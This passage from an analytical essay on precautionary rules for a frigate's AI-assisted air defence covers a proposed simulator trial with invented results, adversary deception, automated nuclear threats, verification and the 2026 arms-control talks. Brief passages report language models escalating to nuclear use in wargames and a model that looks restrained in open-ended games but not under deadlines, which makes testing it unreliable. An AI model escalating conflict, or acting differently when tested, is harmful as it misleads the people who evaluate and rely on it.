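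The objection is right about point defence and about weapons that search for targets. The captain cannot learn from these games how often her interceptors will mistake a patrol aircraft for a drone. A navy would also be misusing Payne's 95 per cent figure if it quoted it as the chance of nuclear war.

The objection to relying on data about language models is much weaker for decision-support systems, because armed forces already use language models in them. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war". That judgement comes from one unnamed source, and the chatbot's reported error was a misidentification, not a tendency to escalate. But if the report is accurate,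 a language model has already influenced a decision to confront a nuclear-armed state's ship, and a navy using such a system needs data about language models.

### A trial of the frigate's order

To test the order, the navy could randomly assign 60 crews in simulators to three groups of 20. The first group would follow the navy's ordinary rules on self-defence. The second would follow the same rules plus a general instruction to avoid escalation. The third would follow the full precautionary order, with its warning signs, thresholds, responses and defaults. Elbaum and Panter's result is the reason for the second group, which would help the navy tell whether the order's details make a difference or whether any reminder to be careful would work as well.

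Every crew would face the same 50 objects, of which ten are attacks and 40 are harmless, in a random order. The software would label some of them wrongly. Umpires would decide in advance which interceptors work, so that luck is the same for everyone. They would record four things:

- wrongful engagements, in which a crew fires at a harmless object;
- missed attacks;
- delay, measured from detection to decision, with a separate count of decisions that came after the last useful moment to launch;
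- disagreement, meaning how often two crews in the same group choose different responses to the same object. The earlier test of vagueness asked whether officers recognised a warning sign, whereas here the navy looks at what they do about it.

The simulator could separate time pressure from other factors, which Payne could not do, by showing an identical object at 10 kilometres to half the crews in each group and at 5 kilometres to the other half. If the object approaches at 50 metres per second and the last useful launch is when it is 2.75 kilometres away, the first half has 145 seconds to decide and the second half has 45. If the order prevents mistakes at 145 seconds but causes late decisions at 45, the drafter has to change the default for objects detected late.

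Some runs should also include a failing radio link, a rival whose drones may or may not be automatic, and an interceptor that fires by accident. After an accident, the umpires can check whether the captain sends the prepared message.

Suppose the trial gave these results, which are invented:

| | Ordinary rules | General instruction | Full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful engagements, out of 800 | 40 | 24 | 12 |
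| Missed attacks, out of 200 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| Median time to decide | 15 s | 30 s | 35 s |
| Pairs of crews choosing different responses | 40% | 55% | 15% |

The general instruction would look like a bad idea here, because the full order does better on both kinds of mistake. The choice between the full order and the ordinary rules is harder. The order prevents 28 wrongful engagements and causes six more missed attacks, but a fifth of the objects in the simulator are attacks, which is far from the truth on most days. The navy has to apply the error rates to a realistic mix. For 10,000 objects as difficult as the ones in the trial, the results would be:

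| Share that are attacks | Wrongful engagements prevented | Extra missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 347 | 3 |
| 1 in 2 | 175 | 150 |

The order is worth having in the first case unless a missed attack is more than 100 times as bad as a wrongful engagement. In the second case, it is worth having only if the navy thinks a wrongful engagement is nearly as bad as a missed attack, or worse.

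The analysts should compare crews, not individual shots. If one crew fired 15 of the 40 wrongful shots under the ordinary rules, much of the order's apparent benefit would come from that crew's assignment to the ordinary-rules group. The navy should also set in writing, before the trial, how many extra missed attacks it will accept. Otherwise, whoever drafted the order will be tempted to call the actual number acceptable.

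An essay in War on the Rocks argues that much of a wargame's value lies in the players' reasoning, which is why the discussion afterwards matters. The numbers don't show why a crew fired. Umpires would record the same result for an officer who held fire because she saw sign E and one who held fire because she was still looking for the right page, but only the first followed the order.

Before the crews arrive, language models can play thousands of versions of the scenarios at little expense and find combinations the drafter overlooked, such as two warning signs that require incompatible responses. They could also play the coastal state, but only after somebody has checked that they do it believably. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO–Russia game in the Arctic designed to test this, including whether an AI adversary could operate within limits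 on escalation.

### Why a trial cannot count catastrophes

The trial measures mistakes that might lead to catastrophic escalation rather than the escalation itself. Suppose that one crisis in 1,000 ends in catastrophe under the ordinary rules and one in 2,000 under the new order. Halving the risk of nuclear war would be an enormous achievement, but to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the navy would need about 47,000 simulated crises for each set of rules. At one simulation a day, each set would take almost 130 years.

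Language models could play 47,000 games in far less time, but this would only give a more precise figure for a particular set of game rules, without bringing it closer to the real-world figure. Nuclear use was nearly universal in Payne's game, but absent from the War on the Rocks game until somebody changed one side's goal. Games with human players are also limited as a guide to the real world, because the players know that nobody will die.

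A trial can, however, replace one of the guesses behind *e*, the chance that a mistaken shot leads to catastrophe, with an estimate. The staff guessed a 20 per cent chance that the coastal state would believe such a shot was deliberate. A separate team of people who know that state could play its naval command and see only what it would see, such as a missing aircraft and the captain's message. If they judged 15 of the trial's 76 wrongful engagements to be deliberate, the estimate would be about 20 per cent, with a plausible range of 12 to 30. The navy could then test whether a differently worded message lowers that percentage. The chance of the last stage, a decision to use a nuclear weapon, would still be a guess.

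## Adopting the rule when a rival may not

The crews in the trial would face objects umpires chose in advance, but a real rival would study the order and adapt to it. Critics of restraint expect the frigate to suffer in three ways. The rival's weapons will be faster because nobody has to approve their shots. The rival will fake the warning signs so that the interceptors hold fire. And the rival will be more willing to attack a navy it expects to hesitate.

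### A rival with faster weapons

The order lets the interceptors fire without approval at missiles that leave no time for it, so the captain's defence is weaker against missiles of intermediate speed but not against the fastest ones. Of the missiles flying at 300 metres per second, 4 per cent got through when an officer had to approve each target, compared with 0.8 per cent when the interceptors could fire without approval.

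Her navy can make up for the lost time with more interceptors. If she launches two at once and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, both will miss 4 per cent of the time. She can still launch a second pair, so only 0.16 per cent of the missiles get through, fewer than with the automatic setting, which launches one interceptor at a time. But she would use about 2.1 interceptors per missile instead of 1.2, so she would run out sooner in a large attack. Pairs also help less if a single cause, such as jamming, makes both miss.

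Speed is more valuable to a side that wants to strike first. A rival that launches search weapons without checking the area for nuclear sites might save an hour of planning. The captain's navy can avoid most of that delay by checking the likely areas in peacetime, though it would still have to look for mobile launchers on the day of the launch.

A government may also give up caution because it overestimates its rival. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, can affect the risks countries take with AI in the nuclear domain. A ministry should therefore ask for evidence of what the rival's weapons can do before it relaxes the rule.

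### Faking the warning signs

If the navy published its whole list of warning signs, the coastal state could work out how to fake most of them:

| Warning sign | How to fake it | What that costs the coastal state |
|---|---|---|
| A. Higher nuclear alert | Announce an alert | It alarms other nuclear powers |
| B. Early-warning sensor fails | Switch off a radar | It loses part of its own warning |
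| C. Missed radio calls | Stop answering | Very little |
| D. Nuclear site nearby | Park a dummy missile launcher near the strait | The price of the dummy |
| E. Usual patrol route | Send attack drones along it | More danger for its own patrol crews |
| F. Conditions outside the trials | Jam the frigate's radio and radar | Some disruption to its own equipment |

The coastal state's gain depends on the response to the sign. If sign E only means that an officer must approve shots at slow objects, faking it gives an attacker 30 of the 200 seconds. If sign E made the interceptors hold fire, the drone would get through. Signs that are easy to fake should therefore trigger only responses that do little harm if the sign is fake. The order should require the captain to hold fire only when at least one sign that is hard to fake, such as A or B, is present.

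Repeated deception also becomes less effective. Suppose 10,000 objects a year use the patrol route and ten of them are attacks. Two independent alarms make an attack about 91 per cent likely, just short of the threshold for firing if a mistaken shot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. If the coastal state sends another 90 attack drones along the route, two alarms make an attack 99 per cent likely and the captain may fire. Deception loses its effect only if headquarters updates its figures, and a rival planning one large attack needs the deception to succeed only once.

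The navy can make deception harder by publishing its principles and keeping most of its thresholds secret. It could announce that an officer must approve any shot at a slow aircraft whenever time allows, and that its ships will always defend themselves against incoming missiles. It would not announce its deadlines or how many confirmations it requires.

A rival may still discover some of these limits by sending unarmed drones and watching how the frigate reacts. If the crew starts to respond at some distance between 0 and 32 kilometres, each test can halve the range of possibilities, so five tests would locate the limit to within a kilometre. Charting software could vary the distance from week to week, never going below the safe minimum, and the officers would have nothing more to remember.

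But some limits have to be public, because a pilot can't stay outside a boundary he doesn't know about. Inadvertent escalation often starts when someone crosses a boundary unknowingly. So the captain should still broadcast her safe distance to pilots, even though an attacker will hear it too.

To keep the promise of self-defence, the order needs an exemption based on what an officer can observe, such as a missile flying towards a ship. An exemption for "hostile intent" would be too broad, because it would have covered the crew of the Vincennes, who believed the airliner they shot down was hostile. The exemption should cover only the incoming weapon. Bombing the coastal battery that launched the missile is a separate decision for headquarters, which has more time and can check whether the battery is near a nuclear site.

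### Deterrence and automated threats

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by making it expect failure or punishment. The frigate relies mostly on the expectation of failure. Suppose that firing one missile costs the coastal state one unit, whether or not it hits. If 0.8 per cent of missiles get through, firing is worthwhile only if a hit is worth more than 125 units. If the approval requirement raises that share to 4 per cent, the threshold falls to 25 units. The requirement therefore weakens deterrence, much as stricter voting rules did in Aambø's model. Firing interceptors in pairs raises the threshold to 625 units, so the navy can restore deterrence and still require the officer's approval.

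Deterrence by punishment is harder between nuclear-armed states, because a leader who carried out a nuclear threat would invite nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automation can make such a threat more believable, since a computer does not take the consequences into account unless somebody programs it to. They compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws away the steering wheel. The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Dead Hand. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker.

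To test their argument, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed two samples of the British public and 117 members of parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order because there were so few of them.

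This is how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the ordinary one:

| | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia carries out its threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% for both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
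| Expected chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, which is puzzling because they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. Because the MPs saw both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to compare, although earlier research supports this kind of design.

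Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" in a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). They also point out that a real government would struggle to prove its system existed, because it would be unlikely to share the code with an enemy who might find a weakness in it. A government might even bluff, hoping for the benefits of automation without the risks. Survey participants had no reason for such doubt, because they read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

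The experiment provides little reason to put the frigate's interceptors on automatic. Automation makes a threat more credible when a person would be reluctant to carry it out, but nobody doubts that the captain would shoot down a drone that was attacking her convoy. Schwartz and Horowitz mention conventional deterrence only as a subject for future research.

For nuclear weapons, however, the results give governments a motive to reject restraint, or to pretend that they have. Headquarters should therefore treat a rival's claim to have automated its nuclear launch as grounds for declaring sign A, even if the claim may be a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves oppose such systems, and recommend that nuclear-armed states make their forces better able to survive a first strike, since this reduces the temptation to automate retaliation. Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation also opposes automated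 launch in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, because he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

### Acting alone, reciprocity and no-first-use pledges

A navy that adopts the rule on its own gets much of the benefit regardless of what its rival does. If the captain avoids shooting down a patrol aircraft by mistake, her country avoids the resulting crisis whatever orders the coastal state gives its own forces.

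The invented trial results show how far a rival could exploit the rule before the navy would be better off without it. The full order prevented wrongful engagements with 3.5 per cent of harmless objects but caused an extra 3 per cent of attacks to be missed. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a wrongful engagement, the order is worth keeping as long as fewer than about one object in ten is an attack. If the usual rate is one in 1,000, the rival would have to increase its attacks more than a hundredfold to make the order a mistake. The navy could write into the order that the ministry must review it if attacks reach the break-even rate of about one in ten.

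The coastal state also has a reason not to exploit the rule, because hiding attack drones among its patrol aircraft until the navy stops requiring approval would put its own pilots in more danger. Both governments want to avoid a war that neither intended. This shared interest helps against accidents and misunderstandings, but it will not restrain a government that has already decided to fight.

Under a reciprocal rule, each side would follow the precautions as long as the other did. This would protect the captain from the coastal state's mistakes as well as her own, and make two automatic systems less likely to trigger each other. But a misunderstanding could end the rule. Suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has broken it. If the rule ends at the first apparent breach, it has only a 9 per cent chance of lasting five years, even if neither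 side breaks it. If the two sides investigate first and clear up nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance rises to 79 per cent.

Both sides could also pledge not to be the first to use autonomous weapons. The model is a pledge like India's not to use nuclear weapons first. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India told a UN meeting in October that it was ready to turn its pledge into a multilateral legal commitment.

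A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an interceptor that fires on its own looks just like one that fires with an officer's approval, so the two sides could disagree about who had broken the pledge. They would also have to exempt point defence, because ships have carried automatic guns for decades. Worst of all, the pledge stops protecting anyone once one side believes the other has broken it, which is most likely during a battle. A navy could still make the pledge in addition to its own rule, so that the captain's precautions would remain in force if the pledge collapsed.

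### What a rival can verify

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its promises. An inspector who finds the interceptors set to require approval learns little about how they will be set the next day, because the crew can change the setting in seconds and the navy can install new software overnight.

One partial solution is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. The code will almost certainly change if anybody alters the file. The navy could let inspectors compare fingerprints from before and after a crisis without showing them the software. But the inspectors would also need to know that the interceptors were running that file.

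Even full access would not be enough to verify software built on a language model. Fujimoto and Benz say no method can verify whether a model will escalate. Testers can try only some of the situations a model might face, and it may behave differently in the rest. For example, GPT-5.2 looked restrained in Payne's open-ended games, but not when there was a deadline.

A reciprocal rule should therefore focus on behaviour the other side can see. The coastal state can check with its own radar that armed drones stay 30 kilometres from its early-warning sites. It will also know whether the captain answers its radio calls and explains a mistaken shot within ten minutes. It cannot know whether an officer approved that shot, so the approval requirement works better as a unilateral rule.

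Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding ban on automated nuclear launch, although they doubt that anyone could verify compliance. They argue that a public commitment would mean heavier consequences for violators, especially if each country also wrote it into domestic law. That is a good reason to want the ban, but their experiment suggests that some governments might gain from breaking it in a crisis.

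### Diplomacy in December 2026

None of the main international texts on autonomous weapons or military AI has a rule that commanders should take more care when there are signs of catastrophic escalation. Most of the negotiations concern the law of war or human control over nuclear weapons.

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Members decide by consensus, and before the conference Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accused some states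 of using this requirement to block progress.

The conference agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

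The experts' December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), indicates what the instrument might contain. It proposes that states limit each weapon's area, duration, number of attacks and types of target. The purpose of these limits is compliance with the law of war, though they would also help to contain a faulty weapon. The draft doesn't mention escalation. One provision would restrict autonomous weapons to military objects, which would still allow attacks on early-warning radars.

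The experts agreed a final version in September, after what Austria described as last-minute deletions and changes by a few delegations. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the experts' chair says the final version covers the law of war, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. At the same meeting, Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions.

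In the preamble to its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, but a preamble does not set rules for commanders.

In a second resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command and control systems, including any that use AI. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had made a similar promise in 2022.

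Non-nuclear states continue to press for such a commitment. At a meeting in early December 2026, 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

Talks on military AI in general are at an early stage. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes an informal exchange in Geneva in June as the first such gathering under UN auspices. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI in November by 79 votes to 57, but that the text explicitly excludes military uses.

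Direct contact between the United States and China may be a more useful model for the captain's headquarters. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. The two governments remain far apart on broader rules. CNews reported that at the Security Council that month, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation.

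If the frigate and the coastal state had an incident channel, it could carry the captain's explanation after a mistaken shot, though it would not limit what either side's weapons may do. The two governments would have to decide beforehand who may use it and who will answer at any hour. They would also need to test it regularly, because an unanswered call is one of the warning signs on the captain's list.
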